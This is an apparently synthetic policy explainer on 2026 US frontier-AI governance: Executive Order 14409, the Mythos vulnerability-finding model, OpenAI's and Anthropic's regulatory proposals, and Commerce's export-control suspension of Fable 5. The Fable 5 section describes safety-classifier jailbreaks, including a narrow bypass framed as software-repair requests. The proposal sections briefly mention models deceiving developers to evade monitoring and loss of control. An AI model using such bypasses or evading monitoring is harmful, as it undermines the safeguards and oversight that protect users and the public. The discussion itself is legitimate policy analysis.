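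The opposite charge is that companies capture policy by persuading officials to remove rules or never write them. The experts in the 2024 interviews worried mainly about this, and about rules that are too weak. Defenders of preemption answer that they want one set of rules, not none, and that small companies suffer most from conflicting ones. They have a point about AI law in general, because states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025. But the argument doesn't work well against the frontier laws, because there are only three, they follow the same template, and they exempt small companies.

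These three laws provide more evidence of companies weakening rules than of companies using them against smaller rivals. New York dropped its audits after industry pressure, and the companies that petitioned the FCC wanted state requirements removed without first securing a federal replacement. Anthropic's part in the Illinois law is harder to classify. Amendments responding to concerns from Anthropic and others clarified auditors' qualifications, which could make audits more credible, and protected company secrets, which could make audits reveal less. It is unclear which of these changes Anthropic wanted.

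## Why was the 2026 order on frontier models cancelled and then signed?

While federal agencies worked against state AI laws, White House staff were drafting their own safety measure. President Trump refused to sign it on May 21, 2026, when some technology executives were already flying to Washington for the ceremony. Twelve days later he signed nearly the same text, without a ceremony, as Executive Order 14409.

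### The model that prompted the order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

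Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The company also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos sound impressive, but outsiders reported similar results. In its May 22 update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic cited Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated serious in freely available software. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model estimated.

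Repairs went much more slowly. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The argument for giving defenders a head start is that anyone who gets a similar model could find the flaws that are still unpatched. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such a model within six to twelve months.

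Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The White House also stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). So officials were already deciding who could use one frontier model, with no published rules for doing so.

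### The factions inside the White House

At the end of April, the office of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross began discussing an order with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large technology companies. The companies commented on the wording and said what they could not accept. The office's lawyers asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Politico reporting retold in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026).

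Politico's source said the draft never went through the usual review by other agencies, but Kahn describes weeks of negotiation between departments. Both accounts could be right if the departments negotiated informally. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre to keep leading model evaluations, the intelligence agencies wanted to lead them instead, and Bessent was already running much of the response to Mythos. The draft gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the most important decision, Treasury a new clearinghouse for software flaws, and Commerce a consulting role. A technology industry source complained to Axios that nobody had explained what Treasury knew about the subject.

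Two senior officials described three camps to Politico:

- David Sacks, a venture capitalist, wanted light regulation so that American companies could stay ahead of China. He had stepped down as Trump's AI "czar" in March but still co-chaired the president's science council.
- Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted developers to give the government a first look at new models voluntarily.
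- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, which they feared would end up in China.

The National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, doesn't clearly belong to any of these camps. In May its director, Kevin Hassett, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". But Semafor reported that opponents of the order found allies among the council's officials, and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, reportedly worked with Sacks to rule out licensing.

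Tech Policy Press reported that Sacks answered Hassett on television, arguing that the real problem was Chinese and other models, which would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. He said the government should strengthen American systems instead of constraining American companies. This is a good argument against a licence, but it also supports much of the draft, because most of its provisions dealt with defending computer systems.

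Some of Trump's populist supporters wanted him to go much further and have the government test and approve powerful models before release. Steve Bannon, a former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter that week urging him to do so. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79% of Republican voters supported safety testing before release.

### What happened on May 21

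The White House began briefing companies on the order on Tuesday, May 19 (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026, *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*). The next day it invited company leaders to a signing ceremony planned for Thursday afternoon. Officials had briefed Sacks, who told them he could live with the order, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*.

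Sacks began to object on Wednesday night and called the president on Thursday morning. A White House official said Sacks acted "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it" (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

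Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, which he did not specify, and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He also said the order "could have been a blocker", according to The Washington Times.

Many accounts blame the cancellation on three phone calls to Trump, from Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The evidence for Sacks's call is much stronger than for the other two. Semafor and The Washington Post named all three men, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk wrote that he and Trump talked only after the president declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Both men had reason to deny lobbying against a safety measure, since they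 run companies that build advanced models, but the anonymous officials who named them also had reason to blame outsiders for an embarrassing day.

Vanity may have contributed too. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because leading chief executives couldn't attend at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send lower-ranking executives. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

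### How the order works

The Federal Register published the signed order on June 5 under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In section 2, Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritize defending military and civilian government computers. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including access to powerful models where appropriate.

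Treasury had the same 30 days to form the clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join. If five organisations use AI to scan the same widely used program and report 400 possible flaws, the clearinghouse is meant to keep them from duplicating one another's work, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches go out first. This is a sensible response to the backlog that Mythos created, although the clearinghouse can't make anyone install a patch.

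Section 3 sets up the early-access process, which agencies had 60 days to design:

1. Officials build a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and security rules protect the developer's technology.
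4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get the model early.

The order has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model qualifies. It also does not explain what happens if officials find a model unacceptably risky, as Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* points out.

In the order's text, the 30 days are the days before the trusted partners get the model. Many reports wrongly describe them as the days before public release, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the Associated Press report by O'Brien, and a law firm's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

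Suppose a developer plans to release a model to a group of banks and software companies on September 1 and to the public on November 1. The government's early access could begin on August 2, about three months before the public release. The order has no rule about how long the developer must wait between the two releases.

The distinction matters for security because many of the trusted partners are defenders. If the 90-day period in the May draft had applied to Mythos from the day Anthropic announced it, and officials had used all of it, Anthropic's partners would have waited until early July for access. They and Anthropic had actually found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. A long period of government access could therefore delay the people who most need to fix their software, unless officials passed on the flaws they found.

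### What changed between the draft and the signed order

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced the whole leaked draft, so the two versions are easy to compare.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who sets the threshold | NSA director | NSA director |
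| Commerce's role | Agencies consult the head of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST |
| Clearinghouse | Treasury leads | Treasury leads |
| Clause on licensing | Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence | Same wording |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies the same two notable differences. Only the shorter access period changed much for developers.

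The comparison also casts doubt on some of what insiders told reporters. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks secured a voluntary framework and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models, and that Sacks and Baasch had pushed for the licensing clause. But the May draft was already voluntary, applied only to models above a capability threshold, and contained the clause. Sacks may have won these points earlier in the drafting, but they can't explain why Trump rejected one version and signed the other.

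After the signing, Sacks wrote that officials had also agreed to limit the order to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not apply it to small updates such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. The order itself doesn't exempt small updates. If the NSA chose a fixed threshold, every later model above it would qualify, however little it improved on its predecessor. The threshold is classified, so the public can't check whether officials kept to the agreement Sacks described.

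Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14. They got 30 days, so that request is graded *adopted in weaker form*. One person said industry officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. If that is right, that request is graded *adopted as asked*, because the NSA's director decides which models count.

### The objections and the replies

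Critics of the order worried that it might cause delays, that its voluntary process might become compulsory, and that officials might favour some companies over others. Shortening the period from 90 days to 30 addressed only the concern about delay.

Sacks had told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews before release would slow them down and help China. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law scholars who supported the order, accepted that a developer that took part might release its model later than one that didn't. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With 90 days for each review, the government could have been testing all six at once, and it was unclear whether its testers could cope. The two scholars still thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks.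 After the review period was cut to 30 days, Sacks said developers could take part "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

The fear of a compulsory system is harder to answer. Supporters could point to the licensing clause in section 3(c), but it limits only what officials can do under section 3. It doesn't stop them from using other powers, and ten days after the signing Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's models.

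Frazier and Rozenshtein replied more convincingly that the government was already involved in releases. Without an order, they argued, officials would settle terms privately for each company, an alternative that former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless." The White House's limits on access to Mythos support this argument. But the signed order weakens it, because it replaced private requests with a process whose main threshold is secret.

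Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but objected to the power it gives the NSA's director. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. Early access to a strong model is also valuable, and businesses outside the chosen group could be less prepared for new attacks. But someone has to choose who gets a dangerous model first. When Anthropic chose its own partners in April, it picked several of the world's largest technology companies, and the developer still has a say under the order. This addresses the choice of partners but not Londoño's concern about the NSA.

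Others thought the order was too weak. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted to make reporting and monitoring mandatory, and Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to Daily and colleagues. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but criticised the administration for having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

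### Why did Trump change his mind?

The fullest account of the revival is WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies on unnamed officials and other people familiar with the discussions. Wiles worked with Bessent and Cairncross to bring the order back. Officials spent the weekend on it and spoke with Sacks by phone on Monday, June 1. Trump approved the new version that night, and aides finished the wording the next morning.

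According to WIRED's sources, the aides persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework forever. Bessent had an extra reason to hurry, since he wanted to discuss a similar arrangement with China and those talks were on hold until the administration settled its own policy.

The aides' persistence explains the timing better than the leading developers' support does. OpenAI and Anthropic had both favoured the voluntary process before May 21, consistent with their requests in their 2025 letters, but Trump cancelled the signing anyway. Company support still seems to have mattered once the terms changed. Executives at several of the largest developers told the administration that their models would only become more powerful, and Trump reportedly decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. After the signing, Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Meta's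 president expressed support, according to The American Spectator's *Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing Voluntary Federal AI Review*.

The shorter period probably made that agreement possible, because sixty days is a long time for companies that release new models every few months. It also let Sacks claim a victory, and he called the change a "game changer". Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called it a "minor win" for the technology industry and wrote that Sacks had won a battle over timing but "lost the war". Cooksey is right about the text, since Sacks had warned that a voluntary system might become mandatory and then accepted an order that did nothing new to prevent it.

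Transformer instead argues that once a model like Mythos existed, the government had to respond, and lobbying could only delay the response. Fear of an attack does explain why officials wrote the order and why the idea survived its cancellation. But Trump had known about Mythos for weeks when he refused to sign, and the press accounts of the twelve days don't mention a new attack or connect Anthropic's May 22 figures to his decision. Mythos also didn't determine how the government would respond. The government could have kept making private requests to each company, or required tests, as Bannon wanted.

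There may have been no large change between May 21 and June 2. In late May, a White House official told Politico that the order "hasn't been cancelled, it's been delayed", and that all the companies consulted had promised to comply. On this view, Sacks's call interrupted a policy that most of those involved had already accepted. The aides then needed a concession large enough for Trump to sign without appearing to ignore his own objection about China. This is the most likely explanation, since it fits both how quickly the order was revived and how little of it changed.

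The explanation still depends heavily on anonymous sources, many of whom had reason to defend one side. The official who said Sacks had "derailed" the order worked in the White House, which Sacks's call had embarrassed. WIRED's sources credited the aides who revived the order, while a source for Axios credited Sacks with concessions that were already in the draft. The draft and signed texts, Trump's public remarks and the companies' statements are firmer evidence. They show that Trump accepted in June nearly everything he had rejected in May, but not whose argument persuaded him.

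## What did OpenAI and Anthropic ask for in June 2026?

The order that Trump signed on June 2 made early testing voluntary and limited it to cyber capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that had commented on drafts of the order, published plans that went further. OpenAI released a federal blueprint on the day of the signing, and Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework on June 10, along with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies wanted the law to require tests of the most capable models, but they disagreed about what should happen after a bad test result.

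### OpenAI's compulsory test

In its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed to build up the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, before giving it new duties. The process would work like this:

1. Congress makes CAISI a permanent body with its own legal powers and funding. Security agencies lend it experts and data, and it gets access to classified computers.
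2. Once CAISI has enough skill and capacity, developers must submit their most capable models to it before public release.
3. CAISI tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model. It publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline fixed by law, the developer may release the model without penalty.

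OpenAI did not say which models would count as the most capable, or how long CAISI should have to test them. Suppose Congress chose 30 days and CAISI had the staff to test two models at once. If three companies submitted models in the same week, CAISI might not finish the third in time, and the third company could then release its model untested.

OpenAI also wanted yearly audits, reports of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and periodic reviews by CAISI-certified private assessors. The assessors' first priority would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wrote that it already saw early signs of this. Reviews that aren't tied to releases make sense here, because a model can speed up research inside a company long before customers see it. But there is no agreed way to measure such progress, and OpenAI left it to CAISI to develop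 one with the developers and others.

OpenAI publicly supported Trump's order but tried to change one of its main provisions. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Politico that the company would press Trump to move evaluations from the NSA to CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). He also wanted clear criteria for when a model reaches the order's threshold.

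### Why Anthropic went beyond transparency

Anthropic had spent 2025 supporting disclosure rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He said Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy that when requirements are fixed, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort. Disclosure would gather evidence for better laws later.

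Amodei thought that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious software flaws, had provided the evidence. He now compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He welcomed Trump's order as an incremental step.

By Amodei's own standard, the case for regulation is stronger for cyberattacks than for the other dangers he wanted to address. Mythos showed what a model could do to software, but not that models can escape human control or help amateurs make biological weapons, and he wrote only that such risks "may" follow soon. His best answer, in a footnote, is that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. Waiting for a biological equivalent of Mythos before regulating could therefore lead to great harm.

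### What Anthropic's framework would require

Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. A company that earns billions from products built on other developers' models would be exempt, because it hasn't trained a large model itself. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

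The framework deals with four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A covered developer would have to test its models for all four and produce several kinds of document:

- a public safety framework that explains how it evaluates each risk and names the responsible executive, with a yearly certificate that the company has followed it;
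- a "system card" of test results whenever it releases a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, in any of the four areas;
- a public risk report at least every six months, covering its released models and any substantially riskier ones that it uses internally;
- a report to the agency within 15 days of discovering a critical incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

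Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator that has no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models, and say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. Developers might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic conceded that a mature field of evaluators doesn't exist yet.

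Anthropic proposed fines that would increase with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue, but it didn't propose a percentage. If the fine were 1% of revenue, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would owe $200 million, whereas Illinois can fine a developer at most $3 million for a violation of its frontier law.

### The power to block a model

Amodei wrote in his essay that the release of an unsafe model "should be blocked or reversed". Anthropic was more tentative in its framework. It offered the blocking power as a set of options and suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter version.

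An agency with this power would examine the published reports and reviews for four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed and with their safeguards, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

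The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggested four safeguards against misuse of this power:

- *Enforcement through courts.* The agency would have to sue instead of imposing a penalty itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the law could allow temporary measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them, or it could put the lawsuit on a fast track.
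- *Action only on listed violations.* The agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk.
- *Equal treatment.* The agency would apply the same standards to all covered models of equivalent capability. It could not help or harm a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's test record or its dangerous capabilities.
- *Fast judicial review.* A developer could quickly challenge any penalty in court.

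Limiting the agency to listed violations can keep it from acting on the government's own assessment of a model. If an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards would not stop it from helping an amateur make a dangerous virus, the agency can take that finding to a judge. But if the evaluator finds the model safe and government scientists with classified knowledge disagree, the agency can't act on their opinion unless it can show that the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access. Anthropic left a way around this by allowing a government body to serve as the evaluator once that body has the expertise.

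The comparison with aviation overstates this power. The FAA has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval and before the outside evaluator has finished. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's plan as a federal agency that could block a release "from Day 1", but the framework's text doesn't go that far. OpenAI proposed the stricter check before release, while Anthropic proposed the stronger response to a bad result.

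| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | NSA sets the threshold; Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws | CAISI | A government agency that Anthropic does not name |
| Is testing mandatory? | No | Yes, by CAISI before release, once it has the capacity | Yes, by the developer, with regular outside evaluation |
| Who can stop a release? | Only the developer | Only the developer | The agency, possibly only through a court |
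| Risks covered | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research |
| What is public | Little; the tests and threshold are classified | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews |

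### Is a test useful if nobody can act on it?

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's blueprint came in Khan's (2026) line-by-line critique, which has the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued that OpenAI's "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory, because a developer that rejects CAISI's findings can still release the model and face only bad publicity and possible lawsuits. That may be enough for most harms, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. She also objected that the rule on missed deadlines weakens the test most when CAISI is busiest, and suggested a limited extension instead.

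Former White House adviser Dean Ball defended the plan in remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball thought that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was the way to keep evaluation from becoming a licensing system. He thought Trump's order carried more of that risk because its process is classified. Mowshowitz added that a veto might be unnecessary, since the government would act on a truly alarming result with or without specific authority, and the major developers would understand what it wanted and act accordingly.

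Ten days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Commerce issued an export-control order against Anthropic, and the order supported Mowshowitz's prediction. But it is also a good reason to favor Anthropic's approach. If officials will stop a model they consider dangerous whatever the law says, it is better to have a statute that defines when they may do so and gives the developer a quick appeal.

### Models that stay inside the company

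Another objection is that both plans focus on the release of models, although a developer can run a dangerous model on its own computers without releasing it. In response to Amodei's essay, Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI rather than its deployment.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a company's risk reports would have to cover any model it uses internally that is substantially riskier than its released ones. But the reports could come late. If a developer published a risk report on January 1 and a week later started using a much stronger model to automate its research, it would owe no system card, because it hadn't released the model, and its next risk report wouldn't be due until July. It is also unclear whether the agency could order the company to stop using the model, because Anthropic's proposed remedies apply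 to "deployment", which it uses to mean internal use in some passages and public release in others.

Under OpenAI's plan, the certified assessors would examine "highly capable internal deployments". OpenAI didn't say how often, and nobody could order a company to shut one down. Neither plan meets Amadori's main demand, because both would still let a developer train a model of any size. Amodei accepted that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon.

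### Do the plans favour large companies?

When Amodei's essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, a charge OpenAI also faces.

Anthropic's financial thresholds exempt small companies. OpenAI promised to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups but gave no threshold, so Khan called the protection "asserted rather than engineered". She compared the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Anthropic's proposal would also place requirements on companies that grow past its thresholds, but they can at least see those thresholds in advance.

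Khan was more worried about who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies whose models it will measure, and whoever designs the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. Some cooperation is unavoidable because those companies have much of the expertise. She recommended that CAISI keep the final say over its methods, publish them and have outsiders check them. She added that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself instead of creating an industry of private assessors.

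Anthropic's remedy of restricting a model already in use would be almost worthless for models that anyone can download. Once people have copies of the weights, neither a court nor the developer can take the model back, so a regulator that wanted to control such a model would have to act before release.

### Where the other developers stood

Google proposed a private regulator. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, said the company preferred an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify "independent, voluntary audits". Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls this body a frontier AI regulatory organization and lists existing organizations it could be modeled on, including the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which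 polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Industry representatives would help govern the body and pay for it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a version that could become stricter. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that formal requirements could follow once the tests had been shown to work. Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Elon Musk, whose company xAI had already agreed to let federal experts test its models, also praised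 it publicly.

Supporters of Hassabis's plan may still disagree about a veto, since a company can welcome voluntary tests that might later become compulsory while hoping that they never do. The plan interested the administration. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his plan that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

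Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that frontier models need an assessment before release. He told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the government had been right to act on a security risk in Anthropic's model Fable 5 but that export controls were the only tool it had available. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

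By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the government in a July newspaper column to speed up AI development instead of restricting it, and wrote that the benefits of distributing AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin", according to Quartz (2026). In an August essay, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, according to *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). The essay accompanied a new family of Meta models that anyone can download, so his argument also favors Meta's own products. But he has identified a real drawback of the other companies' plans: if only a few developers can afford to pass the tests, safety rules could concentrate power in those companies.

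### What only Congress could grant

The advocacy group ARI (2026) describes the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI plans as blueprints for federal legislation. Anthropic itself wrote in its summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the blocking power would go beyond both current law and the bills then before Congress. But the two June plans also contain requests that the president or his agencies could have granted without new legislation.

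| Request | Who asked | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block or restrict dangerous models | Anthropic | Congress |
| Compulsory government evaluation before release | OpenAI | Congress |
| Compulsory safety reports and outside reviews | Both | Congress |
| Permanent legal status and secure funding for CAISI | OpenAI | Congress |
| CAISI leads evaluations instead of the NSA | OpenAI | The president, by changing his order |
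| Federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not passed through a recognised safety evaluation | OpenAI | The White House and agencies, through purchasing rules |
| Tighter chip export controls | Both | Commerce; Amodei also supported bills in Congress |
| Reserve of control equipment for power and water systems | Anthropic | Agencies, under existing defence-production powers, if Congress provides the money |

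The executive branch is therefore not to blame for failing to create a blocking power or compulsory tests. But a president can ask Congress for such a law, and in the first half of 2026 the White House's main legislative effort on AI was to override state rules.

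## What happened when the government used the power to block a model?

Anthropic proposed a federal power to block dangerous models on June 10, 2026, the day after it released its model Fable 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department blocked Fable 5, which stayed offline for 18 days. Commerce used export controls because it had no AI statute to act under.

### The four days of Fable 5

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that models this strong pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", meaning they could help attackers in ways a search engine can't. It therefore put safety classifiers, which are filters that look for dangerous requests, between the model and its users. The filters can't sort requests perfectly, partly because a security engineer and a criminal may type the same question.

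Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities. When it released the model, Anthropic said that narrower methods would still work and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

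Researchers at Amazon found a narrower method, and the government learned of it. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company hadn't agreed. Officials may have asked before June 9 or in the three days after. Anthropic described the joint testing in its statement but didn't mention a request to pause.

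Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He required the company to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that evening and left its older models running.

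### What worried officials

Lutnick didn't explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Two explanations came out through other channels.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the bypass. By its account, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a method that involved asking for help repairing software. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few simple, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass.

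The official who spoke to Axios gave a different reason, saying the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a bypass by training a better filter, but nothing it did to Fable 5 would make government computers safer. The dates fit the second explanation well. In his June 2 order, President Trump had given agencies 30 days to prioritize the defence of government computers, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. But Anthropic also built a new filter in those weeks, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

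Anthropic's best argument was against the standard that officials had applied. It suspected that no developer can make a model immune to every bypass, and argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Its argument that this bypass was harmless is weaker. A demonstration shows only the minimum that a method can do, so a bypass that reveals simple flaws in one program might reveal serious flaws in another. Anthropic said it had seen no such case, but it had a commercial interest in returning the model to the market. Officials have not published any evidence that the bypass was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed.

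### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

Suppose a bank in Chicago gives 2,000 employees access to Fable 5 through a single company account. Anthropic can tell that the requests come from Illinois, but not that 60 of the users are Indian or German citizens. Under the export rules, some of those 60 may not count as foreign persons, because permanent residents are exempt. To keep serving the bank lawfully, Anthropic would have had to check the status of every employee, and do the same for all its other customers, within an hour and a half. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

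Transformer argues that officials knew all this and used export controls to take the model away from everyone. That is plausible, since the official quoted in Axios wanted the model locked down, which goes further than keeping it from foreigners. If Transformer is right, Commerce used an export law to control a release inside the United States, which no statute lets it do directly.

The legal basis is weak even for foreign users, because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. Commerce also had two possible routes through the export statute, and each has a gap:

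- *A notice to one company.* BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, can send an "is informed" letter without consulting anyone. But a Canadian engineer at Anthropic isn't one of the military-intelligence users covered by the rule that Lutnick cited.
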